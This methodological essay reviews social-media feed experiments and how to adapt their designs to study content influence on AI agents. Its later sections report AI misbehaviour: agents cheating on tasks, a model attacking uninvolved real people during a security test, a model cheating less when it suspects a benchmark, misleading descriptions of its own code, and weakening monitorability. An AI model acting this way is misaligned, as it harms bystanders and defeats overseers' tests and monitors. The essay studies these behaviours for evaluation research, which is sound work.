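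The combined time results for all five rankers probably come almost entirely from the two Jigsaw rankers. They are almost identical to the figures that the supplement gives for those two alone. A simple average of the five rankers, including Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X by half a minute, gives a rise there of 0.13 minutes, less than half of the reported 0.32. The statistical model probably explains this. It compares people only with others who enrolled and started treatment on the same dates, and the researchers gave most of the control group the Jigsaw rankers' September start date. The three later rankers would then have had almost no control participants to match, and would have contributed almost nothing to the combined figures.

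### Small and sustainable, or too small to be sure of

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on polarization is small, but argue that it matters because a platform could apply the same change to everyone and leave it running. They cite a review of other ways to reduce hostility between the parties, which found an average effect of 5.4 points, but most of these were one-off interventions whose effects they expect to fade. They put the long-run rise in American affective polarization at 0.6 points a year, so a drop of 1.5 points would undo two and a half years of it. They also expect a larger effect from a full rollout, which would reach phones, change what users share with each other and give politicians and journalists a reason to post differently.

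Those are reasonable predictions, but the experiment tested none of them. The paper also goes further than its evidence in claiming that the effect is sustainable. It combines the two later surveys into one estimate, so readers can't see whether the effect grew or shrank between November and January. The researchers argue that the effect had settled by the end, based on the technology industry's experience of how long users take to adjust to a new algorithm. That experience may not apply to how users feel about a party.

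The estimated reduction in polarization, 0.027 standard deviations, is also nearly as large as the 0.031 that Allcott and colleagues estimated for leaving Facebook altogether. It would be surprising if reranking a few minutes of browsing a day did as much. The estimates for all five rankers are negative, which the team considers encouraging, but all five are compared with the same control group. If polarization in that group rose by chance, every ranker would appear to reduce it.

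The team's result barely conflicts with those of Meta's 2020 experiments, which found no effect, because Guess and colleagues' confidence intervals of about ±0.03 standard deviations are wide enough to include an effect of 0.027. The team suggests that the results differ because the experiments tested different algorithms.

Piccardi and colleagues' result gives the Challenge less support than it seems to. The blog post presents their 2.1 points, Levy's 0.96 and its own 1.5 as the start of a replicable pattern. But the 2.1 points measure warmth towards the other party, while the other two figures measure the gap between the parties. In the Challenge, about half of the drop in polarization came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, and neither half was statistically significant by itself. If the thermometer ratings followed the same pattern, warmth towards the other party rose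 by about 0.7 points, a third of the effect on X.

The Challenge is therefore weak evidence that these rankers reduce polarization, and its results are compatible with an effect close to zero. The experiment on X is better evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party, at least for a week during a campaign, but it is one experiment on one platform. In a commentary quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker caution that what was true of Twitter four years ago may not be true of X today.

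Running experiments independently of the platforms is also expensive. Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, or about $43 per person in the final sample.

### Measuring and varying an ingredient for agents

An experiment on AI agents can copy this method much more easily, because the researcher already controls what the harness delivers. But moving posts down a feed reduces people's exposure to them only because people stop scrolling. An agent that receives all 50 posts at once is exposed to the same content in any order, so the researcher has to add or replace posts to change its exposure.

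Classifier errors also make the measured dose less accurate. One Jigsaw classifier, meant to detect nuance, ranked a nuanced comment above one without nuance 88% of the time on its test data, but on real feeds it responded mostly to the length of the comment, and Stray and colleagues dropped it. They kept the language model that judged whether posts would appeal to both parties, although nobody had systematically validated it. Piccardi and colleagues' system recorded a "no" whenever GPT-3.5 Turbo took more than eight seconds to answer a question, so slow responses made some posts look less hostile than they were.

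A researcher should therefore have people label a sample of the posts the agent will read and compare their labels with the classifier's. The classifier should also be a different model from the agent. If the same model does both jobs, a kind of hostility that it fails to recognize won't count towards the dose, and the experiment could miss how the agent responds to it.

Treatments in both directions also help when a behavior is already as frequent as it can be. In the team-chat experiment, every Gemini agent with a silent teammate cheated, so the rate could only fall, and only the honest teammate could have revealed any influence. An experiment on hostile content therefore needs a version of the feed with less hostility as well as one with more. The added and removed posts should come from the same pool and have similar scores.

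Even then, two treatments and a control show only the direction of the effect. Suppose an agent recommends blocking a user in 10% of runs when its feed contains no hostile posts, 20% when it contains two and 30% when it contains four. The rate may rise by five percentage points with each post, or it may jump by ten points at the first and third posts only. Both patterns fit the three results, so researchers would need runs with one and three hostile posts to distinguish them.

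## Earlier exposure, and whether effects last

Most people in feed experiments have already used the platform for years. If the feed has influenced their opinions, a few weeks without it may not change those opinions back. An experiment that only takes the feed away would then find no effect, however large the original influence was. Researchers can check this by also giving the feed to people who haven't been using it.

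### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on active American users of X, recruited through the survey company YouGov in July 2023. X users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them $2.50 to stay on it and answer a final survey. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

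The design contains two experiments. The first measures the effect of switching the algorithm on, by comparing 580 people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed with 626 who stayed on the chronological feed. The second measures the effect of switching it off, by comparing 1,841 people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological feed with 1,918 who stayed on the algorithmic feed.

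Gauthier and colleagues combined questions about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and the war in Ukraine into one index, with higher scores for more conservative or pro-Kremlin answers. Switching the algorithm on raised the index by 0.124 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21, P = 0.004). Switching it off raised the index by 0.017, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.453). Neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarization.

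The raw averages for three of the outcomes show the pattern:

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Not positive about Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

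Only the people who used the chronological feed throughout differed noticeably from the other groups. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, newcomers reached about the same level as its long-term users, and long-term users who switched it off for seven weeks stayed at about that level. A lasting effect would produce this pattern. But the researchers randomized people only within each starting group, so the match between newcomers and long-term users could be a coincidence.

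About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Gauthier and colleagues describe the complier effects as very similar to the intention-to-treat effects. But if compliance was 85% in both groups and everyone else used the other feed, the difference in exposure was 85 − 15 = 70 percentage points. The intention-to-treat effect of switching on, 0.124 standard deviations, would then imply a complier effect of about 0.124 ÷ 0.7 = 0.18, which is noticeably larger.

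The change in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. Participants also knew which feed they had, unlike most participants in Piccardi and colleagues' reranking experiment. But the researchers didn't tell them the hypotheses, and knowing which feed they had seems unlikely to have changed their opinions of Zelensky.

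### Whether the two effects differ

One significant effect and one insignificant effect don't establish an asymmetry, because the difference between them could itself be due to chance. If the algorithm affected everyone equally and its influence disappeared when it was off, the two switches would have equal and opposite effects. Their sum would be zero. Instead, it is:

0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141

The published P-values imply standard errors of about 0.043 for switching on and 0.023 for switching off. The two estimates come from different participants, so the standard error of their sum is √(0.043² + 0.023²), or about 0.049. The sum, 0.141, is therefore about 2.9 standard errors from zero. If the true sum were zero, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about four times in a thousand.

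The estimate for switching off is more precise than the one for switching on because three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.06, so switching off probably reversed at most a quarter of the effect of switching on, if the algorithm had originally affected both groups equally.

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said they had expected some effect on attitudes but not such a one-sided one (Dolan, 2026, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*).

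### How follows could preserve an effect

Gauthier and colleagues propose that people followed activists the algorithm showed them, and that a chronological feed keeps showing posts from those accounts. They have evidence for several steps of this explanation. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% of those in the chronological feed. News organizations wrote 11.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological one. Conservative posts were also more common in the algorithmic feed (17.1% against 14.6%).

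The researchers then examined which accounts people followed, among the 2,387 participants who had agreed to share this. People who had switched to the algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists than those who had stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on follows.

The algorithm promoted liberal activists about as much as conservative ones, but people didn't follow more liberal activists. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, told T-invariant in *Social Networks* that this is an indirect sign that right-wing content was more engaging. She added that the study can't show whether the algorithm deliberately favors conservatives or maximizes engagement.

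The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The extension recorded both feeds, so it showed what people who had switched to the algorithm would see if they switched back. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5). The two groups' feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

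That is about three times the difference in conservative posts between the algorithmic and chronological feeds (2.9 points after adjustment). New follows may matter more than ranking, but the estimate is uncertain because only 599 people ran the extension at the end. If a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, the estimate is based on roughly 150 people.

Each participant had only one assignment, so nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The study shows that new follows would change the feed someone returned to after the algorithm was switched off, but not that the person's opinions would stay changed. A summary from Nature Asia nevertheless describes the effects as enduring after the algorithm is removed, and Costa makes a similar claim in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, a summary for Bocconi University. T-invariant calls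 the shift irreversible in an interview with Zhuravskaya, although she says there that the researchers cannot tell how long it lasts.

An effect can also last in two ways. New follows may keep supplying the content that changed someone's opinion, or the opinion may remain after the content has gone. Unfollowing the activists would reverse the effect only in the first case. To tell the two apart, researchers could switch people to the algorithm for seven weeks, return them to the chronological feed, and remove the new follows for a random half. If opinions moved back only in that half, the follows were sustaining the effect.

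### People had chosen their feeds

The asymmetry might not involve earlier exposure at all. The experiment assigned feeds at random, but participants had chosen their own feeds before it began. Those who had been using the chronological feed had switched away from the default algorithmic one. They were slightly older than users of the algorithmic feed, more often white and more often college-educated (63% against 56%), and more likely to use X for serious news.

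Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each starting group to resemble the other on these traits, and the results held. They also used the traits to predict who would have started on the chronological feed, and the effects did not vary with that prediction. But they acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Someone who is strongly affected by the algorithm might choose the chronological feed for that reason, and would then react when the algorithm was switched on. People who are content with the algorithm may be the ones it never influenced, in which case switching it off would not change them.

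Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected reactions from four outside academics, who all considered the research rigorous. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, called the idea that the effect persists probably the study's most important contribution, but repeated the concern about unmeasured differences between the groups. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid said nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over a longer period.

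This objection is serious because researchers cannot make the missing comparison with existing users. It would require switching the algorithm on for people who like algorithmic feeds but have never had one. Researchers could approximate it by randomly assigning feeds to people opening their first account.

### Whether the finding explains Meta's null results

The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram tested only the removal of an algorithm that people had used for years. The same test on X also found no effect, but switching the algorithm on did have one. Gauthier and colleagues therefore suggest that Meta's algorithms may have had political influence that the 2020 experiment could not detect, because people kept following the accounts they had started following while the algorithm was on. Frances Haugen raised a similar objection, that users had already joined huge groups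 by 2020.

Earlier exposure is a plausible explanation for the null results in the Meta experiments, but the evidence for it comes from X. A null result from switching an algorithm off is equally consistent with the algorithm never having had any influence. Earlier exposure also doesn't help explain the result for affective polarization, the best-known outcome of the Meta experiments, because switching X's algorithm on didn't change that either. If earlier exposure is hiding an effect, the X experiment suggests that the effect would be on opinions about current issues.

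Gauthier and colleagues add that their mechanism may explain why leaving a platform sometimes changes attitudes when switching off its algorithm does not, since people who leave also stop seeing the accounts they follow. But leaving changes much else about a person's day, and the effect on votes in the 2020 deactivation experiment did not meet its registered threshold.

Earlier ranking may also have changed what other people post. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. A participant who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who learned to write for the algorithm. Even switching everyone at once might not quickly reverse that. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by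 separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulated Italian Twitter and found that a chronological feed for all users made audiences less segregated, but its model takes the posts as given.

### Where an AI agent keeps its past

A person's earlier exposure is spread across memory, habits and the accounts they follow, and no researcher can erase it. An AI agent's earlier exposure can be in four places, and a researcher can clear three of them:

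| Place | How content gets there | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer trains the model on it | Not possible for the experimenter, who can use invented topics instead |
| Current context | The harness supplies it during the session | Delete the text or start a new session |
| Stored memory | The agent or harness writes a note about it | Delete the note |
| Choices | The agent follows an account or saves a source | Undo the choice and use a new account |

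A model's training data can produce the same kind of misleading null result as a person's years on Facebook. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of articles that a certain diet is unhealthy. Ten more posts against the diet may not change its advice, and removing them won't either, even though the earlier articles influenced it heavily. Psychologists would call this saturation, because earlier exposure has already produced most of the possible response. Posts about an invented diet avoid the problem because the model can't have read about it.

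Stored memory can affect an agent only if the agent or its harness writes a note. Hagar's experiment skipped that step by supplying the notes. An agent that responds strongly to notes might still rarely write them.

An agent's choices work like following an account on X, and their effects can extend beyond the harness. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used agents to compare X's algorithmic and chronological feeds, with each account browsing both. The paper acknowledges that an agent's actions on one feed may update X's model of the account's preferences and so change the other feed. Wiping the agent's memory would leave that model in place, and X would keep selecting posts based on the agent's earlier actions.

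### Beliefs that shift as context accumulates

Most of the evidence so far concerns content in the model's current context. Geng and colleagues asked models a question, had them carry out a task that filled the context with text, and asked again. They measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two positions. To measure actions, they gave the model a job in which its choice of tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies a view on veganism.

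In one task, two models spent ten rounds debating moral dilemmas or whether to answer risky requests. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, half of them conservative and half progressive, and then answered questions on subjects such as gun control. In a third, a model researched the same figures online. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the answer or action changed. The models date from 2025.

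| Model | Debate: beliefs | Debate: actions | Reading: beliefs | Reading: actions | Research: beliefs | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
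| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |

The models' beliefs shifted less after research than after reading. Geng and colleagues point out that research agents often save short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents, so the models probably saw less of the text.

These percentages count changes in any direction, so they overstate agent susceptibility. After reading, GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated answers. But its answers moved only 7.2 percentage points towards the conservative side after conservative texts, and 1.4 points towards the progressive side after progressive ones, an average of 4.3 points towards the text. Since 13.5% of answers changed in total, about 9% must have moved towards the text and between 4% and 5% away from it. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs, which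 a comparison group that read placebo content would have measured.

The amount of text also mattered. When one model spent up to ten rounds trying to persuade another, the second model's stated beliefs changed early, while its actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Conservative texts had more effect as they got longer, up to 80,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all. The models already leaned progressive, which left less room for movement in that direction.

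Geng and colleagues also tried to find which parts of the texts influenced the answers. Even when they blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most related to each question, Grok 4 still changed between 83% and 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts. They conclude that a text's broader framing matters more than its specific statements about the topic. However, they used software to pick sentences similar in meaning to the question, so they may have missed passages that influenced the answer without resembling the question. In Hu and colleagues' much shorter feeds, deleting a single post could change a model's answer.

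None of this shows that the shifts last. Geng and colleagues measured them immediately after the task and say that how long they persist remains unexplored.

### A design that tests persistence

An experiment that tests whether effects last must randomly assign agents different histories. For example, one group of agents could read complaints about an invented ferry company over several sessions, while another reads placebo posts of the same length about the ferry's menu. Both groups would then stop receiving posts about the ferry and work on unrelated tasks before a user asks each agent whether to take the ferry.

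Before that question, the researcher copies each agent's saved state several times and clears something different from each copy. The carry-over is the difference that remains between the two histories:

carry-over = E[Y after complaints] − E[Y after placebo]

The two groups must keep the same parts of their past and receive no new complaints. With *Y* as the percentage of runs in which the agent advises against the ferry, the results might look like this:

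| Kept from earlier sessions | After complaints | After placebo | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and memory | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Context only | 46% | 20% | 26 points |
| Memory only | 38% | 20% | 18 points |
| Saved sources only | 26% | 20% | 6 points |
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

In this invented case, memory alone preserves 18 of the 30 points. The carry-over from context and from memory adds up to more than 30 because both hold much of the same information, so clearing only one would understate its contribution. The last row is a check on the experiment. Because the model has not changed, an agent with nothing left from earlier sessions should behave like a new one. If agents with the two histories still behave differently by more than chance, something has survived the clearing, perhaps a forgotten file or an account that the platform recognizes.

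Researchers need to test saved sources in two ways, once with the sources live and able to publish new complaints, and once with their contents replaced by neutral text. An effect that appears only when the sources are live comes from renewed exposure. Gauthier and colleagues propose this explanation for their results on X.

Researchers can also "remove" content in more than one way. If the harness stops delivering complaints, the old ones may still be in the context. If the researcher deletes them, the agent's own replies may remain, including one that called the ferry unreliable, and the agent will read them again before it answers. Researchers should therefore test one copy of the agent with the complaints deleted and the replies kept, and another with both deleted. They should also ask the question in separate copies at each stage, because an earlier answer left in the context could influence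 a later one.

A researcher can use the same agents to repeat the X experiment without its selection problem. Fresh agents receive complaints or placebo posts, which measures the effect of switching the complaints on. Experienced agents, with their memories intact, continue to receive complaints or switch to placebo posts, which measures the effect of switching the complaints off. If the two effects aren't equal and opposite, the agents' preferences can't explain the difference, because the researcher assigned their histories at random.

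Experienced agents will also often respond less to new complaints. Suppose ten posts raise the rate from 20% to 50% in fresh agents but from 38% to 52% in experienced ones. The experienced agents had already moved most of the way before the test began, so they may be no more resistant than the fresh ones. Researchers who test only agents with long histories could mistake the smaller increase for safety. They can measure how quickly the influence fades by repeating the test after one, five and twenty unrelated sessions. Sessions are a better measure than days because an agent's memory changes when the harness adds or rewrites notes, regardless of how much time has passed.

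## Attitudes, stated views and actions as outcomes

A change to a feed can affect one outcome and not another. When Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's algorithm, people's engagement with the platform rose by 0.14 standard deviations and their views on policy and current events shifted by 0.12, but a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization changed by only −0.004. A study that used only the combined measure would have found no political effect.

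The table compares outcomes across the main experiments on people. Effects are in standard deviations unless a cell gives another unit, and a blank cell means the outcome was not among the experiment's main results.

| Experiment | Exposure or use | Views on issues and events | Affective polarization | Partisanship, votes or turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues (chronological feed) | Time on Facebook down 21% | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change in turnout |
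| Nyhan and colleagues | Like-minded share of feed down from 54% to 36% | No detectable change | No detectable change | |
| Allcott and colleagues (2020 election) | Days of Facebook use down 83% | No detectable change | −0.03, missed registered threshold | Small shift away from Trump, missed registered threshold |
| Levy | Visits to opposing outlets up 79% | No detectable change | −0.03 | |
| Bail and colleagues | 24 opposing retweets a day added | Republicans 0.11 more conservative | | |
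| Piccardi and colleagues (less hostility) | Hostile posts down 91% | | Other party rated 2.1 points warmer | |
| Stray and colleagues | Time down on Facebook and Reddit, up on X | | −0.03 | |
| Gauthier and colleagues (algorithm on) | Engagement up 0.14 | 0.12 more conservative | No detectable change | No detectable change in partisanship |

Exposure and use change most, partly because researchers change them directly. A feed that ranks like-minded posts lower will show fewer of them. The order of the other outcomes is less clear. In one experiment on X, views on current events changed but affective polarization didn't, while Levy found the reverse. The type of content changed in each experiment may explain some of this difference. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile partisan posts down the feed and measured how people felt about the other party, an outcome closely related to the treatment.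 No experiment in the table found a clear change in partisanship or voting.

### Rigid attitudes and combined questions

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisanship and affective polarization are too rigid to change much in a few weeks. Someone who has supported a party for twenty years has already seen many reasons to like or dislike it, but may know little about a new criminal investigation. Suppose an attitude were the average of everything a person had read on a subject. Fifty new posts would make up 5% of the total for someone who had already read 950, but half of it for someone who had read 50. Real attitudes are more complicated, but for the same reason, a null result for partisanship is weak evidence about whether posts change opinions on a new subject.

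Researchers often combine several questions into one index, which reduces the number of tests and averages out some of the noise in each answer. If a treatment moves each of *k* questions by δ standard deviations, and every pair of questions has correlation ρ, the effect on their average is:

δ × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

If the answers to three questions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and each changes by 0.1, the index moves by 0.12. This may be why the overall index on X moved as much as any of its parts (0.11 for policy priorities, 0.08 for the Trump investigations and 0.12 for Ukraine). But if only one of the three answers changes, the index moves by 0.04. An index can also hide opposite changes, as the political knowledge index did in the 2020 deactivation experiment.

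Gauthier and colleagues built their indices with principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to questions whose answers tend to vary together. Because the weights reflect how people differ from one another, the question that the feed affects most may get little weight. They also published the results for each question, so readers can check whether this happened.

### Answers that seem to be wanted

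A participant who guesses that a study is about political hostility may report less of it because that seems like the helpful answer. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Researchers can reduce it by hiding the purpose of the study and giving both groups the same survey. They can also look at behaviour that nobody asked about. In the X experiment, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists, which is harder to explain as an attempt to please the researchers.

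Demand effects are a larger problem with AI agents. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and the agent reads the researcher's question in the same context as the content under test. If a post argues for a policy and the researcher then asks for the agent's view of that policy, the agent may agree because agreement looks like the expected reply.

### Persuading an agent about an unrelated subject

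Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation*, tested whether persuading an agent on one subject changes its stated views and whether it affects the agent's work on another subject. They used three small models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each model with several personas, which were one- or two-sentence instructions about its style.

The agent first chose between two opposing claims, for example that university tenure should stay as it is or that it needs reform. It then read one sentence of at most 28 words arguing for the claim it had rejected, and went through a "commitment loop" of further steps meant to get it to commit to a position. The researchers asked the question again, gave the agent eight unrelated distractors, and asked a third time. They counted a stance as lastingly changed if the agent switched its answer the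 second time and kept the new answer the third time.

The sentences used five tactics. Anchoring, for instance, makes a demanding request first so that a milder one seems reasonable. The table gives the percentage of stances that changed lastingly:

| Tactic | GPT-4.1 nano | Mistral Nemo | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 51.5 | 32.7 | 86.7 |
| Logical appeal | 63.3 | 42.3 | 71.9 |
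| Authority | 69.4 | 43.9 | 75.0 |
| Evidence | 68.4 | 45.9 | 80.6 |
| Urgency | 66.3 | 41.8 | 65.8 |
| Anchoring | 65.3 | 43.4 | 67.9 |

Llama changed 87% of its stances with no persuasion tactic and between 66% and 81% with one, so every tactic scored 6 to 21 points below the baseline. Without that baseline, Llama would look like the most persuadable model. Jeong and colleagues describe it as having "high baseline susceptibility", but if susceptibility means the change that content causes, Llama's was negative here. For GPT-4.1 nano, the tactics added 12 to 18 points to a baseline of 51.5%, a much smaller effect than the raw percentages suggest.

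Jeong and colleagues define two controls for this part of the experiment, one with only the three questions and one that adds a neutral text and the commitment loop. They compare browsing behaviour with the neutral-text control, but they don't specify which control supplies the baseline in the stance table. If the baseline used only the questions, the extra 12 to 18 points for GPT-4.1 nano combine the effect of the persuasive sentence with that of the commitment loop. If the baseline included the loop, the loop may have caused many of the baseline changes.

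An agent asked the same question twice will sometimes change its answer even if nothing happened in between. This is called test-retest noise. Suppose an agent gives the opposite of its usual answer 20% of the time. Its two answers will then differ in 32% of cases (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) although its usual answer never changed, so a count of changed answers will be too high. The measured difference between groups, however, will be too small, because noise makes both groups' answers more alike. If a text changes the usual answer of 20% of agents, the measured difference will be 12 points (20 × (1 − 2 × 0.2)) instead of 20.

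Noise of this kind can't explain the baseline for GPT-4.1 nano or Llama. Two independent answers to a two-option question differ at most half the time, even when both options are equally likely. At the second question, GPT-4.1 nano had changed its answer in 80% of baseline trials and Llama in 87%. Something in the procedure must have pushed them away from their first answers. It may have been the commitment loop, or the repeated question may have suggested that the first answer was wrong.

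Researchers should therefore also ask every question on the same schedule without the treatment. They can avoid most of the problem by making many copies of the agent, giving half of them the text to read, asking each copy the question only once, and comparing the two halves' answers.

### What happened to the agents' work

After the persuasion stage, Jeong and colleagues gave the agents an unrelated task, either researching a topic online or writing code. The research results for GPT-4.1 nano include both controls:

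| Average per run | No added text | Neutral text | Persuasive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 150 | 150 | 750 |
| Time (seconds) | 83.1 | 61.5 | 95.9 |
| Searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Different pages visited | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Different websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

According to the paper's abstract, persuasion increased time by 56% and the number of websites by 16.3%. Both figures are relative to agents that read neutral text. Compared with agents that read no added text, agents that read persuasive text took only 15% longer and visited about as many websites. Relative to no added text, the neutral text made agents 22 seconds faster and the persuasive text made them 13 seconds slower, which accounts for the 34-second gap between the two groups, allowing for rounding.

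A neutral text is normally the better control, but this one was a poor placebo because it changed browsing time more than the persuasive text did. Testing several neutral texts would show whether something about this one made agents hurry. The agents were also weak by current standards. Their instructions required at least five websites, but they averaged fewer than three in every condition.

The change in browsing was similar whether or not the agent changed its stance. The 491 runs in which it did averaged 94.8 seconds and 3.2 searches, and the other 259 averaged 97.9 seconds and 3.0 searches. In a smaller test about whether someone may jump the queue at a deli, agents that kept their original view searched more than those that changed it (7.2 searches against 5.3). Jeong and colleagues treat these comparisons as descriptive because they could randomly assign the persuasive text but not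 whether it changed the agent's stance.

On coding tasks, persuasive text led agents to work faster and make larger revisions. Here too, none of the three models showed a detectable difference between agents that had changed their stance and those that hadn't.

The researchers then compared combinations of persona and tactic. The combinations with the largest changes in stated views did not reliably show the largest changes in behaviour. This is good evidence against using stated views as a substitute for measuring behaviour, but only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, since there were at most a few dozen combinations and both measurements were noisy.

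In another version of the experiment, Jeong and colleagues skipped persuasion, told the agent what it believed and instructed it to act consistently with that belief during the next task. Agents told that they believed the claim made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 among agents told that they disbelieved it. The researchers conclude that a genuine change of belief affects behaviour more than mere agreement does. However, instructing an agent to believe something and act on it doesn't establish a genuine belief. The effect was also in the opposite direction from that of persuasion, which had increased searches.

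The control for this version is also a problem. It told agents that they had seen the claim, had formed no belief about it and should not let it influence them. Agents given this supposedly neutral instruction made 4.3 searches, compared with 2.5 for agents given no added text, which is a larger change than the stated belief produced.

The topics were deliberately unrelated to the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether an agent persuaded about tenure would act differently when advising a university. A study of influence should include an action that the content is relevant to. For example, a researcher could have an agent read complaints about a ferry company and then book a trip, and record both the booking and the agent's stated opinion of the company.

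Stated views and actions can differ in serious cases. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation. During a security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model often attacked even where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the danger.

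### Models that suspect a test

Behaviour is also an imperfect outcome, because a model may act differently when its input suggests that researchers are watching. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested agents on a programming task that offered a tempting way to cheat. When an added sentence described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed (57% to 53%). The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but the drop is larger than most effects of content in the agent experiments.

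This can distort a study of influence in two ways. If every agent suspects a test and behaves well, there may be too little bad behaviour left for the content to change. The problem is worse when the treatment looks artificial. Suppose a message's content has no influence on cheating, but its odd wording raises the share of agents that suspect a test from 20% to 60%. If suspicious agents cheat 7% of the time and the others 34%, the cheating rate will fall from 28.6% to 17.8%. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the content reduced cheating, when the fall came from more agents suspecting a test.

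Suspicion of being tested seems to be common in the newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an audit in which Anthropic inspected Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, an automated judge linked signs that the model recognized a test to a particular choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether recognizing a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

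Reading a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test helps only if those signs appear there. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch an agent misbehaving are weakening, and the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. A more direct check is to tell a randomly chosen half of the agents in each group that they are in a test, then see whether the content has the same effect in both halves. Treatment and placebo posts should also look equally natural.

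Järviniemi and colleagues' investigation gives a reason to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. A model that reaches this conclusion too easily could make the same mistake outside a test.

### Checking automated judges

Some actions are easy to score, such as editing a test file to cheat. For others, researchers often use a language model as a judge. Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5 mini grade the agents' research reports from 1 to 5. Reports by persuaded agents scored 0.20 points lower overall than reports by agents that had read no added text, and reports by unpersuaded agents scored 0.10 points lower. The judge saw only the task and the finished report, not the pages the agent had visited, so its scores for correctness and grounding partly measure how plausible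 the text sounds. The researchers do not report checking these scores against human graders.

Human graders can be wrong too. When automated graders marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice skimmed the solutions and at first thought the graders were wrong, because the model's descriptions of its work sounded honest. But the code used slightly different numbers from the ones the model had described, and the differences mattered. Human graders should therefore examine what an agent did before reading the agent's own account.

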